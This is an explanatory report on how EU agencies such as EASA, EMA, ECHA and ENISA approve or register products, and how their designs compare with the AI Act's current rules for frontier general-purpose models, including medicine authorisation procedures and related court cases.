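# EMA, ECHA and ENISA as alternatives to the EASA model for governing AI

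## The four agencies and what EU law asks of a frontier model today

The European Union controls several kinds of risky product through specialised agencies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) runs the EU's register of chemicals, and the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) drafts schemes under which other bodies certify digital products. The four are designed quite differently, above all in how much the agency itself decides and in whether a company needs permission before selling a product.

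No agency of this kind exists for artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024 and contains rules for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. But a company can still put such a model on the European market without anyone's approval. If the EU wanted to require approval, it could copy the design of four of its existing agencies, in whole or in part. EASA is the simplest baseline because it does nearly the whole job itself.

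### Agencies, and four terms that people mix up

An EU agency is a body with its own legal personality, staff and budget, which EU legislators set up to do one specialised job. It is separate from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Although the agency has the expertise, the law often leaves the final decision to the Commission for a constitutional reason. Since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has let EU institutions give outside bodies only clearly defined executive powers that a court can review, and never a wide discretion to make policy. An agency can safely make a binding decision on whether a wing can carry a certain load. Deciding whether a toxic chemical is useful enough to tolerate is much closer to making policy, so there the agency advises and the Commission decides.

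Product law also distinguishes between authorisation and registration. *Pre-market authorisation* means that nobody may sell a product until a public authority has examined and approved it, as a medicines authority did for ibuprofen. *Registration* means that nobody may sell a product until its maker has filed required data, but no authority has to decide first that the product is safe. For example, the manufacturers of the acetone in nail varnish remover had to file what they know about its hazards.

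*Certification* is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets a published set of requirements, such as the security certificate for the chip in a passport. *Conformity assessment* is a check, done before sale by the maker or an outside body, that a product meets the legal requirements. A toaster manufacturer does the check itself, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, but a pacemaker manufacturer must use a notified body, an independent organisation, usually private, that a member state has designated to carry out these assessments.

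Certification and authorisation sometimes overlap. An aircraft type certificate is a certification in form, but it has the effect of an authorisation because an airline cannot put an uncertified design into ordinary service. For any proposal about AI, the legal effect of the document matters, not its title.

### The EASA model

EASA works under Regulation 2018/1139. International aviation law gives certain duties to the state in which a company designs an aircraft. Under *Article 77* (2018), on EASA's website, the agency carries out for the member states those duties that concern design certification and mandatory information on continuing airworthiness, so a manufacturer deals with one design authority for the whole EU. National authorities keep other work within the same system. Under EASA's *Article 62* (2018), the agency and the national authorities each assess the applications they receive,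 issue or renew certificates, and oversee the certificate holders.

The central document is the type certificate, which covers a design and not an individual aircraft. EASA's *Aircraft certification* divides the route to it into four steps:

1. The design company presents its project once the design is mature enough, and EASA fixes the *certification basis*: the safety and environmental requirements in place on the date of the application.
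2. The company proposes a certification programme. This has to deal with novel or unusual features of the design and state how the company will demonstrate compliance.
3. The company demonstrates compliance, by analysis and by tests on the ground and in the air, and EASA's specialists examine the evidence.
4. EASA closes its technical investigation and, if satisfied, issues the certificate.

The company that designs an aircraft produces most of the evidence for its certification, and EASA decides whether that evidence is good enough. The company also needs EASA's approval as a design organisation. According to EASA's *From idea to the sky*, it must show that it has the right organisation, procedures, competencies and resources. The law allows EASA to grant an approved organisation the privilege of issuing some certificates and approvals itself.

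To pass the legal test, the applicant must show that the design complies with the certification basis and that it has no feature that makes it unsafe to operate or environmentally incompatible. Under the second condition, EASA could refuse a design that meets every written requirement, which gives the agency some protection against hazards that nobody foresaw when the requirements were written. A regulator of frontier AI would probably need something similar.

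EASA's authority continues after it issues a type certificate. Changes to a certified design need approval, and in an urgent safety problem the agency must determine without undue delay what the companies under its authority have to do. It can also suspend a type certificate. The 2026 entries in EASA's *Certification Information* include a notice of intent to do so, among routine notices of transfers and surrenders. The Commission adopts the general rules for aviation, but it does not approve individual designs.

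### Who decides, and must anyone say yes?

Those two questions are enough to place the other three agencies against this baseline.

| Agency | What it deals with | Who decides | Must anyone say yes before sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Aircraft designs | EASA | Yes |
| EMA | Medicines in the EU-wide procedure | The Commission, after a scientific opinion from EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) | Yes |
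| ECHA | Chemicals under REACH, Regulation 1907/2006 | For most chemicals nobody decides that they are safe; for the most dangerous listed ones, the Commission decides on authorisation | No for most chemicals, which need only registration; yes for the listed ones |
| ENISA | Digital products and services | The Commission adopts each certification scheme; other bodies issue the certificates | Usually not, because certification is voluntary unless another law requires it |

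The EMA model, like EASA's, requires approval before a product can be marketed, but the European Commission grants that approval instead of the agency. The ordinary REACH procedure, which ECHA administers, requires companies to submit data but not to obtain approval. ENISA does not issue cybersecurity certificates and, in most cases, does not control access to the market.

### What the AI Act asks of a model

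The AI Act separates *models* from *systems*. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built with it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The rules for models are in a separate chapter, which requires no licence, certificate or conformity assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is in the Act's top category.

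That category is the *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*. The European Commission explains systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. A model enters the category if it has "high impact capabilities". In practice, the main test is the presumption, given on the Commission's *Article 51* page, that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic additions and multiplications performed in training. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 29 days to perform that many. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives a figure a hundred times lower, 10^23, as an indicator that a model is general-purpose at all.

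The Act uses compute as a proxy for capability but allows for cases where it is a poor one. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It can also change the threshold by delegated act, for instance because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* mentions that the threshold is under review.

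A provider whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission within two weeks. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, this period runs from when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". It can therefore start before training ends, because a company that has planned a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP already knows that its model will meet the condition. The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but the burden of proof is on the provider. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons. The Commission must publish and update a list of the models in the category.

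Four more duties come with the category. Under *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes adversarial testing, that is, deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
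- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

(The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it markets them.)

The article states these duties broadly and gives no figures for how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. The detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. A provider can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard appears. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers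 related to AI Act obligations*.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter is the most relevant part for a comparison with product approval. Under this chapter, signatories should write a *Model Report* before they place a model with systemic risk on the market. The report describes the model, documents how the company identified, analysed and mitigated the systemic risks, and gives the company's reasons for concluding that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company should submit it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by the time it places the model on the market. If the Office agrees, a company acting in good faith may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim report first.

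The Model Report somewhat resembles the safety file that an aircraft designer or a drug company submits, but it doesn't need approval. The AI Office may read it, ask questions and object, and the company may launch in the meantime. In the terms above, the report is closest to registration, in which the maker files data and no authority decides beforehand that the product is safe. It is a little weaker than registration, because the filing is a commitment under a voluntary code, and neither Article 52 nor Article 55 makes the sale wait for it.

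Providers of advanced models must have them evaluated before they go on the EU market, but they can do the evaluation themselves or choose a contractor to do it. *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a European Commission press release of 7 July, fairly describes this duty when it says the models "must be evaluated", though the wording can obscure who does the evaluation. The same press release announces a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity, which the Commission expects to be operational in 2027.

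### What the Commission can do about a model

The duties on providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, on 2 August 2026.

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may start by requesting the documentation that the provider must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself after consulting the board of member state representatives. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may appoint independent experts and request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

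According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may ask a provider to take steps to comply with its basic duties. It may ask the provider to mitigate a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has already raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider offers commitments during a dialogue with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

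The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure, withholds information or refuses access. The Commission's *Article 101* page puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

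It is unclear how readily the Commission will use these powers. Its enforcement FAQ calls technical compliance dialogues with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. The FAQ also says that in one important way nothing would change in August 2026.

On paper, the Commission's power to order a model off the market is comparable to EASA's power to suspend a certificate. The main difference is who has the burden of proof. An aircraft company must convince EASA before it gets a certificate, so an unresolved dispute delays the company. A frontier model is already on sale when the Commission has to build a case against it, and it stays on sale while the dispute is unresolved. This arrangement may be right for software that changes every few months, and it is certainly cheaper to run, but it relies heavily on the Commission's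 ability to detect problems from the outside.

Unlike the four agencies, the AI Office is part of the Commission, and the Act defines references to the Office as references to the Commission. The *Meroni* limits on outside bodies therefore do not prevent it from being given discretion, since the Commission is exercising its own powers. The drawback is that one institution makes both the technical and the political judgments, whereas the EMA design keeps the scientific opinion separate from the decision.

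### Article 75(1e): a pre-market check for some systems

One provision of the AI Act, Article 75(1e), makes an EU-level body responsible for a check before sale. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on EUR-Lex as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added it. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the regulation entered into force on 27 July.

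The new paragraph makes the AI Office responsible for conformity assessments and tests of certain AI systems before they go on the market. Notified bodies do the work on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays them directly. The Commission can immediately withdraw the delegation from a body that performs badly. (The drafting is slightly odd, because "shall entrust" requires the Commission to delegate the work to notified bodies, while "in which case" implies that it has a choice.) Under the ordinary route, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page.

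So which systems does this cover? A system has to pass three filters, and very few will.

First, it must fall under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. This covers systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The regulation excludes from the first group systems related to products under the EU's product-safety laws, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions. AI in an aircraft, for example, stays under aviation law. The regulation also amends EASA's founding law so that future aviation rules on AI safety components take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account.

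Second, the system must be *high-risk*. For software that is not part of a regulated product, this means that its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and migration.

Third, the law must require an outside assessment, which rules out almost everything that is left. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers in seven of the eight areas assess their own systems through internal control, with no notified body. In the eighth, biometrics, providers that have fully applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control and a notified body. Those that have not, or that have no standards to apply, must use a notified body. The Omnibus replaced a different paragraph of that article and left these rules unchanged. Its new list of codes for designating notified bodies is consistent with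 them, since the only Annex III systems it includes are those for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition.

In practice, Article 75(1e) covers biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that are part of a very large platform. It applies when standards are missing, or when the provider has not fully applied them or prefers an outside check. The provision on platforms has no exception for regulated products, so in principle it might also cover a medical-device function inside a search engine. The high-risk requirements that an assessor would check apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027, so none of this is urgent for providers.

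Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It offers the model to developers through a programming interface and also sells three products: a general chatbot, a tool that ranks job applicants, and a tool that infers callers' emotions from their voices. The emotion and hiring tools are both high-risk. The emotion tool may need a notified body's assessment, for which the AI Office is responsible, while the laboratory assesses the hiring tool itself. The model that gives all three products their abilities needs no conformity assessment, and neither does the chatbot if the laboratory does not intend it for a listed use.

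The model falls outside Article 75(1e) because that provision applies to *systems* that are high-risk and subject to third-party assessment under Article 43. High-risk status depends on what a system is for, and a general-purpose model has no specific purpose. The Act therefore covers models in a separate chapter, which classifies them by size and capability and contains no assessment procedure to which Article 75(1e) could apply. A notified body might well learn something about the model while examining the emotion tool, but its job would be to check the tool against the requirements for high-risk systems. Questions such as whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon fall under the provider's own duties in Article 55.

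The Omnibus also gave the AI Office investigative powers over AI systems that it does not have over models. The Office's officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms, and the Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For models, Articles 91 to 93 contain no power to enter the provider's premises.

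The Commission could widen the pre-market check without a new law. Article 43 lets it use a delegated act to move the other seven areas of Annex III to assessment by notified bodies, after considering how well internal control works and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. The hiring tool would then need an outside assessment too. The EU would have to amend the Act to require one for the model.

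## How a medicine is assessed by EMA and authorised by the Commission

When the Commission authorises a medicine on the basis of EMA's scientific opinion, the authorisation is valid in every member state. Regulation 726/2004 sets out this route, called the *centralised procedure*. It is compulsory for biotechnology products, gene and cell therapies, medicines for rare diseases, and new active substances against cancer, HIV, diabetes and several other groups of diseases. Other innovative medicines may also use it. National authorities authorise most generics instead.

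### The assessment

The company compiles a dossier in five parts: administrative papers, summaries, data on manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials. As with aircraft, the applicant produces nearly all the evidence. EMA runs no trials itself, but it can ask a laboratory to test samples and can send inspectors to factories and trial sites.

The CHMP, EMA's committee for human medicines, has one member from each member state and up to five co-opted experts. Before a company submits its dossier, the committee appoints two members as rapporteur and co-rapporteur. Each leads a team of assessors, most of whom work for a national medicines agency, and EMA pays those agencies out of the company's fee. National agencies therefore do most of the scientific work, which EMA organises.

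The two teams traditionally assess the same dossier separately, and each writes its own report. If one team overlooks a weakness in a trial, the other has a fair chance of catching it. This doubles the labour, which the agency has begun to reduce. EMA's *Key achievements in 2025* describes new report templates and a more streamlined collaboration in which assessment teams can co-author documents. That probably saves time, but co-authors are less likely to disagree than teams writing separately.

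The committee then combines the reports and sends the company a list of questions about matters such as missing data, doubtful statistics or impurities. The clock stops while the company prepares its answers. The rapporteurs assess the answers jointly, and if problems remain, the CHMP sends a second, shorter list and may invite the company to explain itself in person. PRAC, the committee for the safety of medicines in use, reviews the company's plan for managing risks after launch.

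Finally the CHMP decides, without a set formula, whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The regulation requires a refusal if the company has not properly or sufficiently demonstrated quality, safety or efficacy. Its recitals exclude economic considerations, so a very expensive drug with a small benefit can pass. National health systems decide later whether to pay for it. The members try to reach consensus. If they can't, the majority's position becomes the opinion and the dissenters attach their reasons. According to OncoDaily's *From Ambition to Execution*, the CHMP adopted 92% of its opinions in 2024 by consensus.

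A company that receives a negative opinion has 15 days from receipt to ask for a re-examination and 60 days from receipt to submit its grounds. The CHMP then has 60 days to re-examine its opinion and must appoint a new rapporteur and co-rapporteur. The re-examination covers only the points the company raises and only data that were available when the committee adopted its first opinion, so a company with new trial results has to make a new application.

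### The decision

EMA sends the opinion to the Commission, which drafts a decision and submits it to a standing committee of member state representatives. These representatives speak for their governments, whereas CHMP members are supposed to speak as scientists. The committee usually considers the draft in writing, and a government that doesn't reply by the deadline counts as agreeing. Any member state can ask for a meeting instead.

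A qualified majority against the draft blocks it. Because the decision concerns human health, the Commission also cannot adopt the draft if the committee has no qualified majority for or against it. The Commission then has to amend the draft or take it to an appeal committee, and if that committee has no qualified majority either, the Commission may decide alone. When a government's comments raise an important new scientific question, the Commission suspends the procedure and sends the file back to EMA.

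| Step | Time allowed under the current rules |
|---|---|
| Rapporteurs' first assessment | Days 1 to 80 |
| CHMP's list of questions | Day 120 |
| Company's answers | Clock stopped, normally for up to three months, with extensions |
| Joint assessment of the answers | Days 121 to 150 |
| Second list of questions, if needed | Day 180, with another clock stop |
| CHMP's opinion | By day 210 |
| Re-examination, if the company asks for one | Up to 60 days for the grounds and 60 for the CHMP |
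| EMA sends the opinion to the Commission | 15 days |
| Commission drafts the decision | 15 days |
| Member states comment | 22 days |
| Commission takes the final decision | 15 days |

The last four periods add up to the 67 days people usually quote for the Commission's stage. The regulation sets the 210-day limit and a minimum of 80 days for the scientific analysis, unless the rapporteurs finish sooner. The other milestones before the opinion come from EMA's standard timetable.

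### How long it takes, and how often the answer is no

The legal maximum without a re-examination is therefore 277 days. When the Commission proposed its reform of this law in 2023, it said the real average from submission to authorisation was around 400 days. Most of the roughly four-month difference comes from clock stops, when EMA is waiting for the company to respond. EMA has been trying to shorten them by granting fewer and shorter extensions, and the average extension had fallen by 18%, according to *EMA Slashes Average Clock-Stop Extensions By 18% To Speed Up Drug Reviews* (Sharma, 2025).

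EMA's *Key figures in 2025* reports that the agency recommended 104 medicines for authorisation that year, 38 of them with an active substance new to the EU. It recommended 77 in 2023 and 114 in 2024. The CHMP gave seven negative opinions in 2025, including on drugs for Alzheimer's and Huntington's disease and on a knee treatment made from the patient's own cartilage-forming cells.

Seven negative opinions against 104 positive ones is a refusal rate of about 6%, but this understates how often the procedure stops a medicine. A company can withdraw its application at any time before the opinion, and many do so once the CHMP's questions make it clear that a refusal is coming. A withdrawal looks better to investors than a refusal, although the company must still give its reasons, which EMA publishes with whatever assessment report exists. Companies also drop many weak drugs before applying, often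 after asking EMA for scientific advice on what evidence it would want. The requirement certainly keeps more than seven medicines a year off the market, but the official figures don't show how many.

### What the 2026 reform changes

The Council adopted the reform in September 2026, as The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026) reported. Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November, and the Official Journal published the two acts on 3 December. *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), from EPTRI, a European research network for children's medicines, identifies them as Regulation 2026/2648 and Directive 2026/2649. They enter into force on 23 December 2026, but most of their provisions apply only from December 2028. Until then, a company that applies for authorisation gets the 210-day procedure described above.

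A few parts of the law apply as soon as it is in force. According to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026), these include new tools against shortages, a tradable voucher that rewards companies for developing priority antibiotics, and regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, the authorities supervise the development of a product that could not be developed under the ordinary requirements.

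The CHMP will have 180 days for its opinion instead of 210, and the Commission's stage will shrink from 67 days to 46, according to *EU Pharma Package* (Schröder, 2026). Together that saves at most 51 days. If clock stops stay as they are, an average of 400 days would become about 350, a welcome but modest reduction. EMA will also have 20 days to check each incoming dossier and can reject it if the company doesn't fix critical deficiencies in time. This new rule might matter as much, because weak dossiers presumably need the longest clock stops.

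EMA links the shorter assessment to a simpler structure, in which the number of scientific committees for human medicines falls from five to two, the CHMP and PRAC. Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* explains that the expertise of the other three, which cover rare diseases, children's medicines and advanced therapies, will move to CHMP working groups. A gene therapy for a rare childhood disease shows the reason for simplifying, because it currently involves all five committees. The advanced therapies committee drafts the opinion for the CHMP, PRAC reviews the risk plan, the rare diseases committee checks whether the therapy still qualifies for special incentives, and the paediatric committee handles the plan for studies in children.

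The reform may cause EMA to lose specialist knowledge, since a working group, unlike a committee, can only advise. EPTRI lists keeping dedicated, permanent paediatric expertise within EMA among the challenges that remain after the reform. Patients and health professionals benefit, however, because their representatives will have seats and votes in EMA's committees, as Schröder notes.

Authorisations will also be valid indefinitely by default. At present, an authorisation normally lasts five years and needs one renewal. EMA says the change will avoid unnecessary paperwork. Its committees can still require a renewal on safety grounds.

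### Lecanemab

The reform does not change who decides. The case of lecanemab shows how the division between EMA's opinion and the Commission's decision can work in practice. Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. The Japanese company Eisai applied for authorisation in January 2023.

Lecanemab's main trial had 1,795 participants with early Alzheimer's. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab had worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point dementia scale, and those on placebo by 1.66. The difference was statistically significant but small, and doctors disagreed about whether patients or families would notice it. The drug can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Scans showed swelling in 12.6% of treated patients and 1.7% of the placebo group. Most patients with swelling had no symptoms, but a few cases were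 serious. On 25 July 2024 the CHMP recommended refusal because the delay in cognitive decline did not counterbalance the risk of serious side effects.

Eisai asked for a re-examination, which can't use new data. On 14 November 2024 the CHMP reversed its opinion on the basis of the same trial and recommended authorisation for a narrower group of patients. It excluded people with two copies of a gene variant called ApoE4, who have by far the highest risk of swelling and bleeding. Among the remaining 1,521 trial participants, swelling occurred in 8.9% of those on the drug, and the difference on the dementia scale was 0.53 points, slightly larger than in the full trial. The committee also wanted a controlled access programme and regular brain scans.

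The Commission normally decides about two months after a favourable opinion. In January 2025, however, it asked the CHMP whether safety information on lecanemab that had appeared since November required a change to the opinion, and whether the wording of the risk-reduction measures was clear enough for doctors to apply them correctly. The CHMP answered at its February meeting that its opinion needed no change. The Commission authorised lecanemab on 15 April 2025, on the terms the CHMP had recommended.

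The decision came 152 days after the favourable opinion, more than twice the usual 67, and about 27 months after the application. The Commission's first question, about what had come to light since the first opinion, was reasonable because the re-examination had been confined to data from before that opinion. It is less clear whether the decision needed to take until April.

### Does the Commission just rubber-stamp the opinion?

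The charge of rubber-stamping is largely correct, in the sense that the Commission's decision almost always has the same content as the CHMP's opinion. The law encourages this by requiring a Commission draft that departs from the opinion to include a detailed explanation of the differences. In 2002, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, set a stricter requirement in *Pfizer Animal Health*, a case about an antibiotic in animal feed. An institution may disregard its scientific committee, but its reasons must be of a scientific level at least equal to the committee's. The Commission's health department has no team of assessors who could produce such reasons.

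The Commission has tried to refuse a medicine that EMA recommended. In December 2010 the CHMP, EMA's committee for human medicines, recommended Orphacol, a treatment for very rare disorders of bile acid production in the liver. The Commission objected that the company was not entitled to rely on published literature, and it refused the authorisation in May 2012 despite opposition from member states. The General Court annulled the refusal in July 2013, and the Commission authorised the drug that September.

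The Commission took a softer approach with Translarna, a medicine for a muscle-wasting disease in boys. Translarna had a conditional marketing authorisation, a one-year approval based on incomplete data, and the CHMP advised against renewing it. In May 2024 the Commission declined to adopt that opinion and asked the committee to reassess all the evidence, including patient registry data. The CHMP reached the same conclusion, and in March 2025 the Commission did not renew the authorisation.

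The Commission questioned the CHMP's opinion in all three cases, and the CHMP's view prevailed each time. So the Commission can delay a medicine and make the committee reconsider, but it has little practical power over the outcome. This may be how science and politics should be separated. A benefit-risk judgment about a drug leaves less room for policy than most regulatory decisions, and if the Commission often overruled the committee, companies would start lobbying the Commission. But it also makes the Commission's stage look more like a constitutional formality than a second safeguard. The legislators seem to have drawn a similar conclusion, since they cut that stage to 46 days.

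A company can challenge the Commission's decision in court, but not the CHMP's opinion by itself, because the opinion is only a preparatory step. When judges review the decision, they examine how the committee arrived at its opinion.

### Independent experts, according to the courts

If the CHMP's opinion settles the matter in practice, a great deal depends on the people who shape it. The committee often consults outside specialists, and in a narrow field the best specialists have usually worked with the industry. EMA requires them to declare their interests and restricts their role accordingly. Two disputes about refused drugs reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, with somewhat different results.

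In 2018 the Commission refused the Spanish company Pharma Mar authorisation for Aplidin, a medicine for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The company complained about experts whom the CHMP had consulted. EMA's policy excluded employees of pharmaceutical companies, and in 2020 the General Court held that this could cover staff of a university hospital that controlled a centre producing cell therapies, and annulled the refusal. Germany and Estonia appealed, worried that fewer experts would be available if university hospitals counted as pharmaceutical companies. On 22 June 2023, in joined cases C-6/21 P and C-16/21 P, the Court of Justice agreed with them on the status of university hospitals, set the judgment aside and sent the case back to the General Court.

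In *D & A Pharma*, C-291/22 P, by contrast, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision. The Commission had refused in 2020 to authorise Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, after a re-examination. For that re-examination the CHMP had convened an ad hoc group of experts, although EMA had a standing scientific advisory group for psychiatry. The Court ruled on 14 March 2024 that the CHMP should have consulted the standing group, and that the ad hoc group had included an expert with a conflict of interest, because the expert had a role in developing a rival product. The Court did not require proof that the expert was biased or had influenced anyone. The conflict was enough to taint the group's advice, and through it the CHMP's opinion and the Commission's decision, even though EMA's own policy had allowed the expert to take part.

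The judgment soon affected other applications. Later that month Eisai announced that EMA had postponed the CHMP's discussion of lecanemab for procedural reasons, apparently because the agency had to repeat an expert meeting under stricter rules. In the summer of 2024 the Commission withdrew its earlier refusal to authorise Aplidin because of the judgment and returned the application to EMA. The agency has since revised its policy on competing interests.

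Together, the judgments let a regulator use experts from institutions with some commercial activity, but not experts who personally work on a competitor's product. This distinction is sensible, but in small fields an agency may have to choose between an expert with a conflict of interest and one who knows less.

### The AI Act's scientific panel

The closest equivalent to the CHMP in AI law is the *scientific panel of independent experts*, which advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and a Commission implementing regulation of March 2025 limits it to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission selects members for their expertise. They must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and their declarations of interests are public. They help develop methods for evaluating models and advise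 on which models present systemic risk.

The panel's most distinctive power is the *qualified alert* under Article 90. The panel may send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission may then investigate, but it doesn't have to. The panel can't demand documents from a provider itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so if it shows that it needs the information for its work.

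The panel has about twice as many members as the CHMP but much less to work with. Every applicant has to give EMA a full dossier, and the CHMP can rely on teams of assessors in the national agencies who read it for months. AI providers don't have to send the panel anything. The panel also doesn't have to reach a conclusion about each new model, so the public can't infer anything from its silence about one, whereas a medicine without a favourable opinion normally stays off the market. The Commission must give a detailed scientific explanation if it departs from a CHMP opinion, but the AI Act doesn't require one if it takes no action on an alert.

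Independence could become a harder problem for the panel than it has been for EMA. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, used to work there, or depend on them for research funding or access to models. The principle in *D & A Pharma* comes from the general duty of EU institutions to act impartially, so it isn't confined to medicines. If the Commission ordered a provider to withdraw a model, the provider might well argue that an expert with a conflict of interest had started the process. Its argument would be weaker than a drug company's, because an alert from the panel only starts an investigation and the Commission would have to gather its own evidence before acting. If the EU gave the panel a vote that decided whether a model could be sold, that difference would disappear.

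## Conditional and accelerated approval of medicines

Under the ordinary procedure, a company finishes its clinical trials before it applies. People with a fatal disease and no good treatment can therefore wait years for a drug that already looks promising. To shorten that wait, EU law lets the Commission authorise some medicines on incomplete clinical data, on condition that the company supplies the rest later. The detailed rules for this *conditional marketing authorisation* are in Commission Regulation 507/2006.

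### Who qualifies, and on what terms

A medicine has to belong to at least one of three groups. It may be for a seriously debilitating or life-threatening disease, for a public health emergency that the World Health Organization or the EU has recognised, or for a rare disease, in which case it has what EU law calls orphan status. It must then meet four criteria, which the European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a review of the scheme's first ten years, sets out:

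1. The balance of benefits and risks is positive.
2. The company will probably be able to provide comprehensive clinical data.
3. The medicine meets an unmet medical need, which means that no satisfactory authorised treatment exists or that the new medicine has a major therapeutic advantage over existing ones.
4. The benefit to public health of having the medicine now outweighs the risk that comes from the missing data.

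Under the first criterion, as for any other medicine, the CHMP must conclude that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, although it does so with less certainty. EMA counted 30 successful and 22 unsuccessful attempts at conditional approval from 2006 to mid-2016. Whenever the committee rejected conditional approval, a negative benefit-risk balance was among its reasons. Only the clinical part of the dossier may be incomplete, except in an emergency, when the Commission can also accept gaps in the laboratory and manufacturing data.

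The authorisation comes with *specific obligations*, which require the company to finish ongoing studies or start new ones. The EMA review found an average of about two required studies per medicine, most of which had already begun when the CHMP imposed the obligations.

A conditional authorisation lasts one year. The company must apply for renewal six months before it expires and report on its progress. The CHMP then has 90 days to advise whether the medicine's benefits still outweigh its risks and whether the obligations or deadlines should change. Under *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006), if the company applies on time, the authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides, because a medicine should be taken off the market only for public health reasons. Once the company has met all its obligations and the CHMP is satisfied, the Commission converts the authorisation into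 a standard one.

A company can ask for conditional approval, or the CHMP can propose it. In 16 of the first 30 cases, the company had applied for standard approval, and conditional approval was raised only during the assessment or re-examination. In those cases it was a fallback, because the dossier could not support standard approval. Companies have since become more likely to request conditional approval from the start. They did so for 18 of 26 cancer medicines that received it from 2017 to 2022, as Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*.

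Conditional approval gets medicines to patients sooner because companies can apply before completing their confirmatory trials, which EMA estimated took about four more years. The assessment itself is not faster. For the first 30 medicines approved this way, it took an average of 347 days, including clock stops, when the company requested conditional approval from the start, and 423 days when the idea came up during the assessment. The average for all favourable opinions in 2015 was 333 days.

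### Four schemes that are easy to confuse with it

| Scheme | What it changes | Clinical evidence at approval |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional authorisation | Approval comes before the full data | Incomplete, with the rest to follow |
| Exceptional circumstances | The full data are not expected at all | Incomplete, and likely to stay so |
| Accelerated assessment | The CHMP has 150 days instead of 210 | The usual standard |
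| PRIME | EMA gives a developer early advice and support | The usual standard, unless the medicine also gets conditional approval |
| Rolling review | The CHMP assesses data as they arrive, before the formal application | Depends on the type of authorisation |

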